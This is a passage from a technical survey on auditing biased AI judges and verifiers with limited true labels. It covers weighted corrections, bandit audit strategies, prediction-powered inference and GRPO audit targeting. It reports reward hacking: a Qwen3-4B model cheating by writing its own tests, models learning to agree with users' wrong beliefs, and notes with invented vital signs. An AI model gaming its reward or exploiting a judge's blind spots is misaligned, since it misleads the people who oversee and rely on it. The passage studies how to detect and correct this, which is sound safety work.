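Suppose the judge predicts 0.9 for an answer whose true value is 0.4, and the method checks the answer with probability ρ = 0.05. If it doesn't check, it records 0.9. If it does, it divides the judge's error of 0.5 by ρ and subtracts the result from the prediction, recording 0.9 − 0.5/0.05 = −9.1. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.4. It would be 0.4 whatever the judge predicted, so the judge's bias does not bias the result.

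The learner must know ρ, which must be above zero. If the developer never checked the unflagged answers, no weighting could recover the 180 errors among them. Small probabilities also make the estimate noisy. If the 100 checks on unflagged answers found three errors instead of two, the estimated error rate would rise from 4.8% to 5.7%.

### Waiting for the proxy feedback

Lee and Kosorok's learner acts, sees the proxy feedback, and then decides whether to check. By then the learner can't change the action, but the feedback may show whether a check would be informative.

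Suppose two treatments work equally well for 99% of patients, and one is better for the remaining 1%. After treatment has begun, a cheap test shows whether a patient belongs to the 1%, but not which treatment is better. Only a full examination shows how well the treatment worked, and the learner has a budget of 50 examinations for 10,000 patients.

A learner that must choose whom to examine before seeing the test result gets at most 0.5 informative examinations on average, so there is at least a 50% chance that it gets none and never finds out which treatment is better. Lee and Kosorok prove that with B checks in T rounds, such a learner's worst-case regret is at least T/(8B), which is 25 here and 2,500 for a million patients. A learner that sees the test result first can wait for the first patient in the 1% and examine that one. In their example, one such examination shows which treatment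 is better, and the expected regret is at most 0.5 however many patients follow.

The bound of T/(8B) assumes that only 1 in 2B cases is informative, so the assumed share shrinks as the budget grows. A learner that checked 500 patients at random would almost certainly find at least one of the informative 1%. Waiting therefore helps most when the budget is too small to find informative cases by chance.

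Lee and Kosorok's algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit, keeps a set of candidate policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It checks more often when the policies choose different actions, because a check can't help distinguish between policies that all choose the same one. It also checks more often when the proxy feedback leaves the true value uncertain. Ideally, the probability of a check is proportional to how much the policies' choices differ multiplied by how uncertain the true value is.

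Suppose the prediction is typically off by 0.5 for a tenth of the answers and by 0.1 for the rest. Checking all answers at the same rate gives a variance proportional to 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.034. Checking the tenth with larger errors five times as often as the rest reduces that to (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1)², or about 0.020, with the same number of checks.

For K actions and N policies, the algorithm's regret compared with the best of the policies is at most on the order of

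$$\sqrt{KT\ln N}\left(1+\sqrt{T/B}\right)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if its predictions and uncertainty estimates are wrong, in which case it only wastes checks. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no learner can avoid the factor √(T/B) in general. With B = pT, this is the familiar 1/√p. Waiting for the feedback therefore changes how regret grows only in problems like the medical example, where the feedback points to the informative cases.

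In simulations with 3,000 checks over 100,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than versions that used only one of the two signs. It also beat a learner that checked only the first 3,000 rounds, which is the kind of plan Krueger and colleagues favour when rewards don't change.

Lee and Kosorok also built a test from real viewing data. In each round, the learner recommended one of five videos and saw whether the user watched for more than seven seconds. In a limited share of rounds, it could also check how much of the video the user watched. The seven-second signal helped most when the learner could check 4 to 8% of rounds. At 2%, the learner used most of its checks to get started and had few left to use selectively. At 24%, it had so many checks that their placement made little difference.

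### Covering every place that might matter

A learner may not know which feedback indicates an informative case. Wu (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, considers a developer who is comparing prompts or other configurations of an AI system. The developer sees the type of each question before deciding whether to check the answer. Checks can tell the configurations apart only on some types, and the developer doesn't know which types these are but has a list of the possible sets.

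The safest plan is to spread the checks so that every set on the list gets a fair share. Wu measures how thinly they have to be spread with the *hitting number* τ\*. The developer gives each type s a weight x_s, so that the weights in every candidate set C add up to at least 1, and makes the total weight as small as possible:

$$\tau^* = \min_{x\ge 0}\sum_s x_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s\in C}x_s\ge 1 \ \text{ for every candidate set } C$$

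Take three equally common types of question, on medicine, law and finance:

| Where checks might be informative | Best weights | τ\* |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and one other type | Medicine 1, others 0 | 1 |
| Any two of the three types | 1/2 each | 1.5 |
| Only one type, which could be any | 1 each | 3 |

Dividing the weights by τ\* gives each type's share of the checks, and every candidate set then gets at least 1/τ\* of the checks. In the middle row, each type gets a third of the checks, so two-thirds are informative whichever two types matter. If the developer checked only medicine, no number of checks would reveal differences in law and finance.

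Wu then calculates how many checks the developer needs when there are d pairs of configurations. In one unknown pair, one configuration is right with probability ½ + Δ on the informative types and the other with probability ½ − Δ. All the other configurations are right half the time. If the list of candidate sets is short, the number of checks is on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\tau^*}{\Delta^2}$$

This is d/Δ² informative checks, multiplied by τ\* because only one check in τ\* may be informative. But suppose any tenth of a vast number of question types could be the informative ones, and the same type almost never comes up twice. The developer can't learn which types matter and has to average over all of them, which shrinks the gap from Δ to Δ/τ\*. The number of checks rises to the order of

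$$\frac{d\,(\tau^*)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With d = 5, Δ = 0.2 and τ\* = 10, the formulas give 1,250 checks with a short list and 12,500 without one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu proves that no method can do much better in either case.

In Wu's simulations, spreading the checks this way reliably found the best configuration, but its average total regret was 196, compared with 84 for a heuristic that changed its choice of configuration as results came in. Waiting for the right questions also took time, and in settings where three-quarters of the rounds were uninformative, only about half of the runs used all of their 2,048 checks before they ended.

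The simulations gave the learner the correct list, but a real developer would have to estimate it. Wu tried estimating it on JudgeBench, a set of tasks for testing judge models, using 144 verified labels to fit the model. The resulting methods had about 12 and 16 times the regret of a learner that spread its checks uniformly. In a second test with 32 judges, the fitted method did no better than uniform checks. A later variant did better on the same data, but Wu designed it after seeing the failure. For now, how well the method works depends on how well the developer already knows where checks might be informative.

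### Checking the answers that training will produce

Developers often check answers sampled from the current model. These samples can miss the judge's most dangerous errors, because training changes which answers the model gives. An answer that is rare now may become common if the judge overrates it.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, simulate a model that gives four bad outputs about 0.25% of the time each, or 1% in total. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge scores the bad ones 6. As in the ideal result of RLHF, training multiplies each bad output's probability by exp(βr), which is about 163,000 for β = 2 and r = 6, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the developer finds and corrects only three of the four bad outputs, the trained model will give the fourth one 99.8% of the time. Finding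 all four by sampling the untrained model would take more than 800 checks on average.

An alternative is *envelope sampling*. For every possible output, the developer calculates the highest probability that a trained model could give it if the true reward were anything reasonably close to the judge's score. The developer then samples outputs in proportion to these maximum probabilities. This minimizes the worst-case ratio between how often a trained model gives an output and how often the developer samples it. The final model's regret is at most β/2 times this ratio times the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error.

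The developer first trains a trial model against the uncorrected judge and samples outputs from it. The envelope depends only on how likely the trial model is to give each output, and it keeps unlikely outputs more often than likely ones. The checks therefore cover both answers the judge pushes the model towards and answers it pushes the model away from.

In the simulation, the number of checks needed depended on how many outputs were possible. When the judge overrated the four bad outputs by different amounts, envelope sampling removed more than 90% of the regret within 16 checks if there were five possible outputs, 32 if there were nine and 64 if there were seventeen. When the judge overrated them all equally, the method needed up to twice as many checks. With equal overrating and seventeen outputs, 16 checks gave no improvement, because the method cannot distinguish harmless rare outputs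 from harmful ones and spreads its checks over both. After 64 checks, it had removed at least 90% of the regret in every case. The same number of checks on the untrained model's outputs removed almost none.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because Dandapanthula and colleagues used the true rewards to set a limit on how far the truth could be from the judge's score. A developer wouldn't know that limit in advance.

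They also ran two tests with language models. In the first, users expressed belief in a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreement with them. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time, and training against the uncorrected judge would have raised that to 37.7%. After 256 checks on the model's own answers, the error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% for envelope sampling. Each check corrected the judge's score only for the answer checked, so the test measured the effect of choosing which answers to check, not how well a judge can generalize from the checks.

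The second test used only eight checks. A model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded notes that included vital signs, even invented ones. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing the eight checked notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the checked notes came from the untrained model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The checks came from a stronger language model instead of physicians, so the test doesn't show whether physicians would find the notes more accurate.

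Checking the trial model's outputs without reweighting them may often be enough. This simpler method works if the judge overrates a few rare answers by similar amounts, and it worked in both language-model tests. It fails if the judge underrates common answers, because the trial model then stops giving them. The developer could easily find that error by checking the untrained model's outputs.

### Checking where errors gain the most

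During RLVR, the rewards themselves show where an accepted error will have the most influence. The standard loop described earlier, which compares each answer with others to the same problem, is called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In a group of 16 answers, the value that training assigns to an accepted error falls as more of the answers pass:

| Answers that pass, out of 16 | Value of each passing answer |
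|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 |
| 4 | +1.68 |
| 8 | +0.97 |
| 12 | +0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the groups with the fewest passing answers first. They check every passing answer in a group before moving to the next, and stop once they have checked a fixed share of the passing answers in the batch. This order is the best among rules that check whole groups and choose them using only the number of passing answers, as long as a check is no more useful in a group with more passing answers.

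The reward given to a caught error matters as much as finding the error. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode programming tasks, a passing answer earns 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. If all the passing answers in a group of 16 turn out to be wrong and the developer lowers their rewards to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. Li and colleagues instead give each caught error −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. This exactly reverses the group's effect, so training moves the model away from the errors.

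One experiment started with a version of Qwen3-4B that cheated in about a quarter of its answers, mostly by supplying its own tests. Training ran for 40 more steps, with a budget to check a third of the passing answers. Checking the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Under the same budget rule and penalty, the model still cheated in 36 to 52% of answers in the last ten steps when groups were checked in random order, and in 46 to 56% when individual answers were checked at random. With no checks, it cheated in 53%. The targeted method used about half as many checks as the random ones, because fewer answers passed once cheating became rare.

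Targeting did not always help. Checking 10% of passing answers left cheating above 40% in both runs, while checking 20% was enough to stop it. When Li and colleagues gave caught errors the ordinary failing reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes was no better than checking eight random groups.

Their experiments also show that, for training, a small known bias can be better than very noisy weights that are correct on average. In a second task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with checks on 28% of passing answers. To make random checks match a full audit on average, they had to give each caught error a reward of −5.94. This stopped the cheating, but the model's accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted method. The targeted method is biased because it leaves some groups unchecked, but it came within about two points of a full audit in all three runs.

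Checking groups with few passes first relies on those groups containing a good share of the errors. If all 16 answers in a group contain the same error and all pass, the group is checked last. Checking it would not help this kind of training anyway, because penalizing all 16 answers equally leaves no difference for the model to learn from. The developer would need to catch the error before it appears in every answer, or add a correct answer from another source.

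*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea when there is no automatic verifier. The model answers each problem several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. This works for a while, but training also reinforces wrong majority answers until performance collapses. Wang and colleagues therefore obtain the true answer for some problems, those where it would change the training signal the most. They measure the change as the distance between two lists of values, one calculated from the majority answer and the other from the true answer.

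Suppose five of eight answers agree on 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. If 12 is right, the distance between the training signals from the majority vote and the true answer is 0, and checking changes nothing. If none of the eight answers is right, checking removes the false signal, and the distance is 2.8. If 15 is right, checking also steers the model toward its two correct answers, and the distance is 5.3. Checking is therefore most useful on problems where the model sometimes finds the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

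On three Qwen3 models, choosing problems by this distance gave the largest improvement on mathematics tasks. With the same number of true answers, random selection and the other rules Wang and colleagues compared still ended in collapse.

That comparison used the true answers to choose which problems should get them, so it gives only an ideal to aim for. A developer has to predict the distance without them. Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to do this, using features such as answer lengths, the spread of answers and the model's internal activations. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the second predicts how much a correction would change the training signal. Their method keeps the majority answer where it seems reliable, gets true answers for the most valuable of the other problems, and leaves the rest out of training. With true answers for 20% of problems,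 it beat training on majority answers alone across several model families and sizes, and its results were much closer to those of training with all the true answers.

### Keeping some checks random

All of these methods depend on a prior guess about where the errors are. The learner may estimate its own uncertainty, choose from a list of possibilities, or assume that the truth is close to the judge's score. If the learner is confident in a wrong answer, a targeted method may never check it. Biased feedback makes this more likely, because a classifier trained on the judge's feedback may be confident in the same wrong answers as the judge.

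The usual approach is to check some answers at random. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use a cheap verifier that accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest for a check. If their algorithm never checked accepted answers, it could set the acceptance threshold too low and have no way to find out. It therefore also checks each answer it would accept or reject with a small probability. When a check shows that it accepted a wrong answer, it raises the threshold, with the same correction for the probability of the check. This lets them bound the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers even if the questions change over time.

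Other methods have similar protection. Lee and Kosorok's algorithm keeps a minimum probability of checking wherever the candidate policies disagree, however certain the prediction seems. Wu tested a version that makes a quarter of its choices from the fixed plan covering every candidate set and adapts the rest. It had about 7% less regret than following the fixed plan throughout, and still guaranteed a minimum amount of information from each check.

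Reserving some checks for random answers sacrifices little precision. The variance of a weighted estimate falls as check probabilities rise, and adding random checks never lowers any of them. If a developer uses 400 of 500 checks on suspicious answers and 100 on random ones, the estimate is therefore at least as precise as one from the 400 targeted checks alone or the 100 random checks alone. Its variance is at most 25% higher than if all 500 checks were targeted. Random checks also give every answer some chance of being checked, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the targeting is badly wrong.

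But the random share finds confident errors only by chance. The developer needs 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of answers, and about 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. Random checks can therefore reveal a common error that the learner is confident about, but certifying that an error is rare takes many more checks.

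## Correcting a biased judge's score with a few true labels

Random checks can measure how far off a judge is on average, even though they can't find every error. This average is often enough for a developer who wants a single number, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct.

Suppose a judge model passes 80% of a chatbot's answers, although only 60% are correct:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
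|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 58% | 2% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 22% | 18% | 40% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The developer doesn't know these percentages. The judge scores N = 10,000 answers, and the developer checks another n = 200, drawn at random from the same source, which the judge also scores. Let f be the judge's score for an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and y the verified label. The corrected estimate is

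$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average score over the 10,000 answers. The second is the average difference between the true label and the judge's score on the checked answers. Here they are 0.80 and −0.20 on average, which add up to the true average of 0.60. The estimate is right on average for any judge, because its expected value is E[f] + E[y] − E[f], and the judge's average cancels. This requires the developer to check answers at random, or to use the weights described in the last section if some answers are checked more often than others.

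This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. As they point out, the formula for averages is much older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Lee and Kosorok's bandit algorithm applies the same correction to one answer at a time.

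### How much the judge is worth

The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

The judge's scores have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference y − f is −1 for 22% of answers, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.24 − 0.20² = 0.20. The corrected estimate's variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.20/200, or about 0.00102, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 200 verified labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points. A developer without a judge would need 236 labels to reach 3.2 points, so the judge's 10,000 scores replace about 36 labels.

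Collecting more scores from the judge hardly helps. With a million scores, the standard error would fall from 3.19 to 3.16 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term. To halve the standard error, the developer needs about four times as many checks.

The developer can get a more precise estimate from the same data by giving the judge less weight. Suppose that, by chance, the judge passes 170 of the 200 checked answers, or 85%, and 126 of the 200 are correct, or 63%. The judge's pass rate on the checked answers is five points higher than its overall rate, so these answers are probably a little better than the rest. The formula above subtracts all five points from 63% and gives 58%, which is too large a correction because a pass does not guarantee a correct answer. The share of correct answers is 72.5% among those the judge passes and 10% among those it fails, a difference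 of 62.5 points. Five points of extra passes should therefore add only about 5 × 0.625, or 3.1 points, to the share of correct answers. Subtracting 3.1 points from 63% gives 59.9%.

The weighted version multiplies the judge's scores by a number λ in both places where they appear. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states the formula and notes that it remains unbiased for any fixed λ. The variance is smallest at

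$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

which is about 0.61 in this example. The options compare as follows:

| Method | Centred on | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 scores alone | 80% | 0.4 points | none, because of the bias |
| 200 labels alone | 60% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Corrected judge | 60% | 3.2 points | 236 |
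| Corrected judge, best weight | 60% | 3.0 points | 269 |

If the judge's scores cost nothing and their number is unlimited, the best weighting multiplies the effective number of labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth. Here ρ² is 0.26, so the factor is 1.35, and the judge can never be worth more than about 70 labels for every 200 the developer collects.

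The size of the judge's bias has surprisingly little effect on how many extra labels the judge is worth. Suppose another judge wrongly passes 12% of all answers and wrongly fails another 12%. Like the first judge, it disagrees with the truth 24% of the time, but its average is exactly right. The variance of y − f is 0.24, the same as the variance of the labels, so the unweighted correction gains nothing. Even with the best weight, the unbiased judge is worth about 67 extra labels, slightly fewer than the biased one, because the developer doesn't know that its errors cancel and has to use checks to find out.

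### Weights from a small sample

A real developer has to estimate λ, usually from the same few labels. In theory, the weighted estimate is never worse than the labels alone, since a useless judge gets a weight of zero. But this assumes that the developer knows the best weight, or has enough labels to estimate it well. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens with a limited number. For normally distributed data and unlimited judge scores, using the judge reduces the error only if

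$$\rho > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The correlation must exceed 0.2 with 27 labels but only 0.07 with 200. The judge in the example has a correlation of about 0.51, well above both thresholds.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and make the estimate introduces a small bias and can make the confidence interval too narrow. A developer can avoid both problems by splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. This raises the threshold, to about 0.3 for 27 labels, because each weight now depends on half as many labels.

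*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on simulations: a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By the formula above, using the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1.67 when ρ² is 0.4 and at most 1.25 when it is 0.2. The example judge's ρ² falls between these thresholds. Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 labels.

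### The factor-of-two limit

A better judge would save more checks, but there may not be one for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt studied this case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). They proved that for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method that uses random checks and treats the judge as a black box can beat the best-weighted estimate, so such methods can increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

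Counting the mistakes shows why. Suppose the evaluated model is right 90% of the time and the judge also agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Both are then wrong on 10% of answers, so for each wrong answer the judge catches, it must wrongly fail a correct one. At best, it fails all the wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, and half of the 20% it fails are correct. Only that 20% remains uncertain, which leaves a variance of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge. Using the judge is therefore equivalent, at best, to having 1.8 times as many labels. If the model and judge both have accuracy b, the same calculation gives a factor of 2b, which approaches two only as b approaches 1.

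In the earlier example, the judge agrees with the truth 76% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time, so the theorem does not apply. Using the judge still helps far less than doubling the number of true labels would, because its correlation with the truth is too low.

Dorner and colleagues also show that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, it can reduce the number of checks by a factor of at most 2/ε. For a tenfold reduction, the judge can make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

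In their tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 replaced the expert raters on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. Having the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on the relative accuracy of the judge and the model.

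The factor-of-two limit depends most on the assumption that judging is about as hard as answering. That assumption fails when a program's faults are easy to see once someone runs it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The judge can then be much more accurate than the model it evaluates, and the limit doesn't apply.

### Agreement and rankings

A judge's rate of agreement with human raters is a poor guide to how many labels it can save, though developers often cite it to justify using the judge. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random. The judge's scores will match the true labels 90.5% of the time, yet they contain no information about which answers are correct.

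High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the developer uses its answers as the key. Model A answers those questions correctly plus another 4% of the set, for a true score of 88%. Model B answers them correctly plus another 8%, for a true score of 92%. The judge marks an answer wrong when a model corrects one of its mistakes and right when a model repeats one, so A scores 96% and B scores 92%. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, this reversal always happens when the models correctly answer every question the judge does and more.

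Significance tests can make such errors look convincing. Arawjo found that, for many numerical measures of agreement, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

The correction avoids these problems only if the developer makes it separately for each model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a method that makes it tempting to skip this step. It estimates how often the judge passes wrong answers and fails correct ones, then works backwards from the pass rate to the accuracy:

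$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pass rate}-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are those two error rates, and the denominator is the gap J from the discussion of noisy verifiers. In the example, ρ⁺ = 22/40 = 0.55 and ρ⁻ = 2/60 ≈ 0.033, so the formula gives 0.25/0.417 = 0.60.

Applying the same two rates to a second model without new checks can misstate its accuracy. Suppose the second model writes more persuasively, and the judge passes 65% of its wrong answers instead of 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time, its pass rate is 84%, and the formula puts its accuracy at about 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that developers justify sharing error rates between models, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse a close comparison.

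Correcting for a known bias such as length can also backfire. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge had to pick the best two of seven answers. Removing the judge's preference for length reduced the share of the best two it found from 0.58 to 0.52, because the reference ranking also favoured longer answers. (GPT-4 produced that ranking, so the test doesn't show that the longer answers were better.) Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it measures how far the judge's scores differ from the true labels, without assuming a cause.

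### What to spend on the judge

The judge's scores were free in the calculations so far. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues include their price in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025). Let c_f be the price of a judge's score and c_y the price of a check. If the developer checks answers at random, the best check rate is

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_y}\times\frac{E[(y-f)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)-E[(y-f)^2]}}$$

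This applies as long as the judge's average squared error is well below the variance of the labels. Otherwise, the developer should drop the judge and check every answer in a smaller sample.

The judge in the example fails this test because its average squared error, 0.24, equals the variance of the labels. But the developer can rescale its scores by replacing each pass with 0.725, the share of passed answers that are correct, and each fail with 0.10, the share of failed answers that are correct. This lowers the squared error to 0.1775. If a check costs a hundred times as much as a score, the best check rate is about 17%. With a budget equal to the price of 200 checks, the developer should have the judge score about 1,120 answers and check 189 of them. The standard error is then about 3.2 points, and reaching it without the judge would take a budget about 20% larger. Scoring 10,000 answers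 would use half the budget and leave enough for only 100 checks.

Targeted checks, like those in the last section, can save more. In a test with data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a given precision with about 40% of the budget they would have needed without the cheap judge. This is more than a twofold saving, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Their cheap judge was a small model trained to predict the ratings, and the "true" ratings came from a larger language model instead of people. They also set the check rates using data from other models' comparisons. When they set the rates from the first 200 labels instead, the gains were smaller. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing which answers to check by the judge's estimated uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing at random.

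*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the variance to calculate how many human ratings a study needs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets the developer check results as they come in and stop at any time. In one simulation, all the judges shared a failure that reversed the useful part of their scores on about 8% of the items. The intervals remained valid because they relied on randomised checks, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

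### Experts who can only rule answers out

On some questions, nobody can supply a true label. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. A label that rules out one option is called a *complementary label*. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels.

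Suppose each question has K possible answers and a different specialist for each one. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary one. A correct model never chooses an option that the specialist has ruled out. A wrong model chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), since the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. The developer can therefore estimate

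$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(K-1)\times\text{share of ruled-out options chosen}$$

If a model chose the ruled-out option on 80 of 600 four-option questions (13.3%), it would be wrong about 40% of the time.

Each complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one. For a model with accuracy A, it takes

$$1+\frac{K-2}{A}$$

complementary labels to replace one ordinary label. That is about 4.3 for four options and 60% accuracy. With sixteen options and 20% accuracy, it is 71.

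The developer can combine the two kinds of label by weighting the estimate from each by the inverse of its variance. If the developer asks 800 specialists about four-option questions, about 200 say yes and 600 say no. The 600 complementary labels are as informative as about 138 ordinary ones, so the 800 answers together are equivalent to about 338 ordinary labels. That is more than the judge added in the earlier example, but it took 600 more expert opinions.

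In Yin and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, the combined estimate had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels alone. They generated the complementary labels from the known answers, so the test doesn't show how often real specialists make mistakes. The formula multiplies such mistakes. With four options, a one-point error in the share of ruled-out options chosen changes the estimated accuracy by three points. The method also requires a fixed list of options, which most chatbot questions don't have.

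### From an average to a training signal

A developer can guarantee an unbiased average with any judge, as long as the checks are random and correct, but the precision still depends mostly on the number of checks. This limits how closely the developer can follow a model's progress during training. If a new version of the model is three percentage points more accurate than the last, the developer needs about 1,800 checks on each version for that difference to be twice its standard error with the unweighted correction, even with unlimited scores from the judge.

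An unbiased average also doesn't show which answers the training algorithm should reward. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so subtracting 20 points from every score has no effect. For the same reason, the rescaled scores of 0.725 and 0.10 would produce the same training as 1 and 0. Wrong answers that the judge accepts would still earn the same reward as correct answers.

To change what the model learns, the correction has to differ between answers that the judge scores the same. A developer could estimate the judge's bias separately for each kind of question or style of answer, but each estimate would then rest on fewer checks. With 200 checks divided equally among 20 kinds, each estimate would use ten checks and have a standard error of about 14 points. Reducing each standard error to 3.2 points would take about 4,000 checks in total.

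## Training language models on biased feedback with some true labels

A developer can also use the verified labels directly as rewards. The simplest way is to train on a mixture of true rewards for the checked answers and the judge's scores for the rest. This can fail even with thousands of true labels if the biased scores outweigh them.

### When true rewards outweigh biased ones

Suppose a right answer deserves a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, but the judge scores right answers 0.2 and wrong ones 0.8. The judge then favours wrong answers by a margin b of 0.6. If a random share q of the answers gets true rewards, the average reward of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

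$$q-(1-q)\,b$$

which is positive only if

$$q>\frac{b}{1+b}$$

For b = 0.6, the threshold is 37.5% true rewards. Below it, training favours wrong answers, and more data with the same mixture will not change that. If a model starts out giving right and wrong answers equally often, the ideal result of RLHF with β = 5 is a model that gives the right answer 99.3% of the time when all the rewards are true, 55% of the time when 40% are true, and 7% of the time when 5% are true.

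The threshold assumes that every reward counts equally. If the developer multiplies the checked rewards by a weight w, right answers come out ahead when wq exceeds (1 − q)b. With 5% of answers checked, the weight needed is 19b:

| Judge's margin for wrong answers, b | True share needed with equal weights | Weight needed when 5% are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 11.4 |
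| 1.0 | 50% | 19 |

Weighting every row by one over the check rate, which is 20 here, is enough, so the developer doesn't need to know the size of the bias.

Lee and Kosorok's correction uses the same weight but also removes the judge's bias from the average. At a check rate of 5%, a right answer in the example gets 16.2 when the developer checks it and 0.2 otherwise, which averages 1. A wrong answer gets −15.2 or 0.8, which averages 0. The threshold is gone, but the rewards are now very noisy. Their variance is

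$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,(y-f)^2$$

or 19 × 0.64 ≈ 12.2 for both kinds of answer. That is a standard deviation of 3.5 for rewards whose averages differ by only 1. Training needs roughly 100 answers of each kind before that difference is twice its standard error. This judge is so misleading that ignoring it would help. If unchecked answers got 0 and checked ones got y/p, about 76 answers of each kind would be enough.

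All this noise comes from the random choice of which answers to check. A developer who could sort the answers into two kinds would need to check only one of each. Inverse weighting is useful when the developer can't sort them.

GRPO creates a further problem because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight have the same reward and the eighth, which was checked, has a much larger one. After standardisation the checked answer gets +2.65, whether its weight was 5 or 20. The weights then no longer cancel the check rate, so the average is biased again. A developer can avoid this by leaving the ordinary rewards alone and using the checks in a separate correction to each training step.

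### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues designed such a correction for RLVR, where the developer cannot identify accepted errors from the verifier's verdicts alone. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters along g. Let h be the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. The developer estimates h from checks.

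The obvious correction is to subtract some multiple of h from each step. But answers share parameters, so a change that makes accepted errors rarer can make correct answers rarer too. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of h that points along g:

$$\text{step}=g-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

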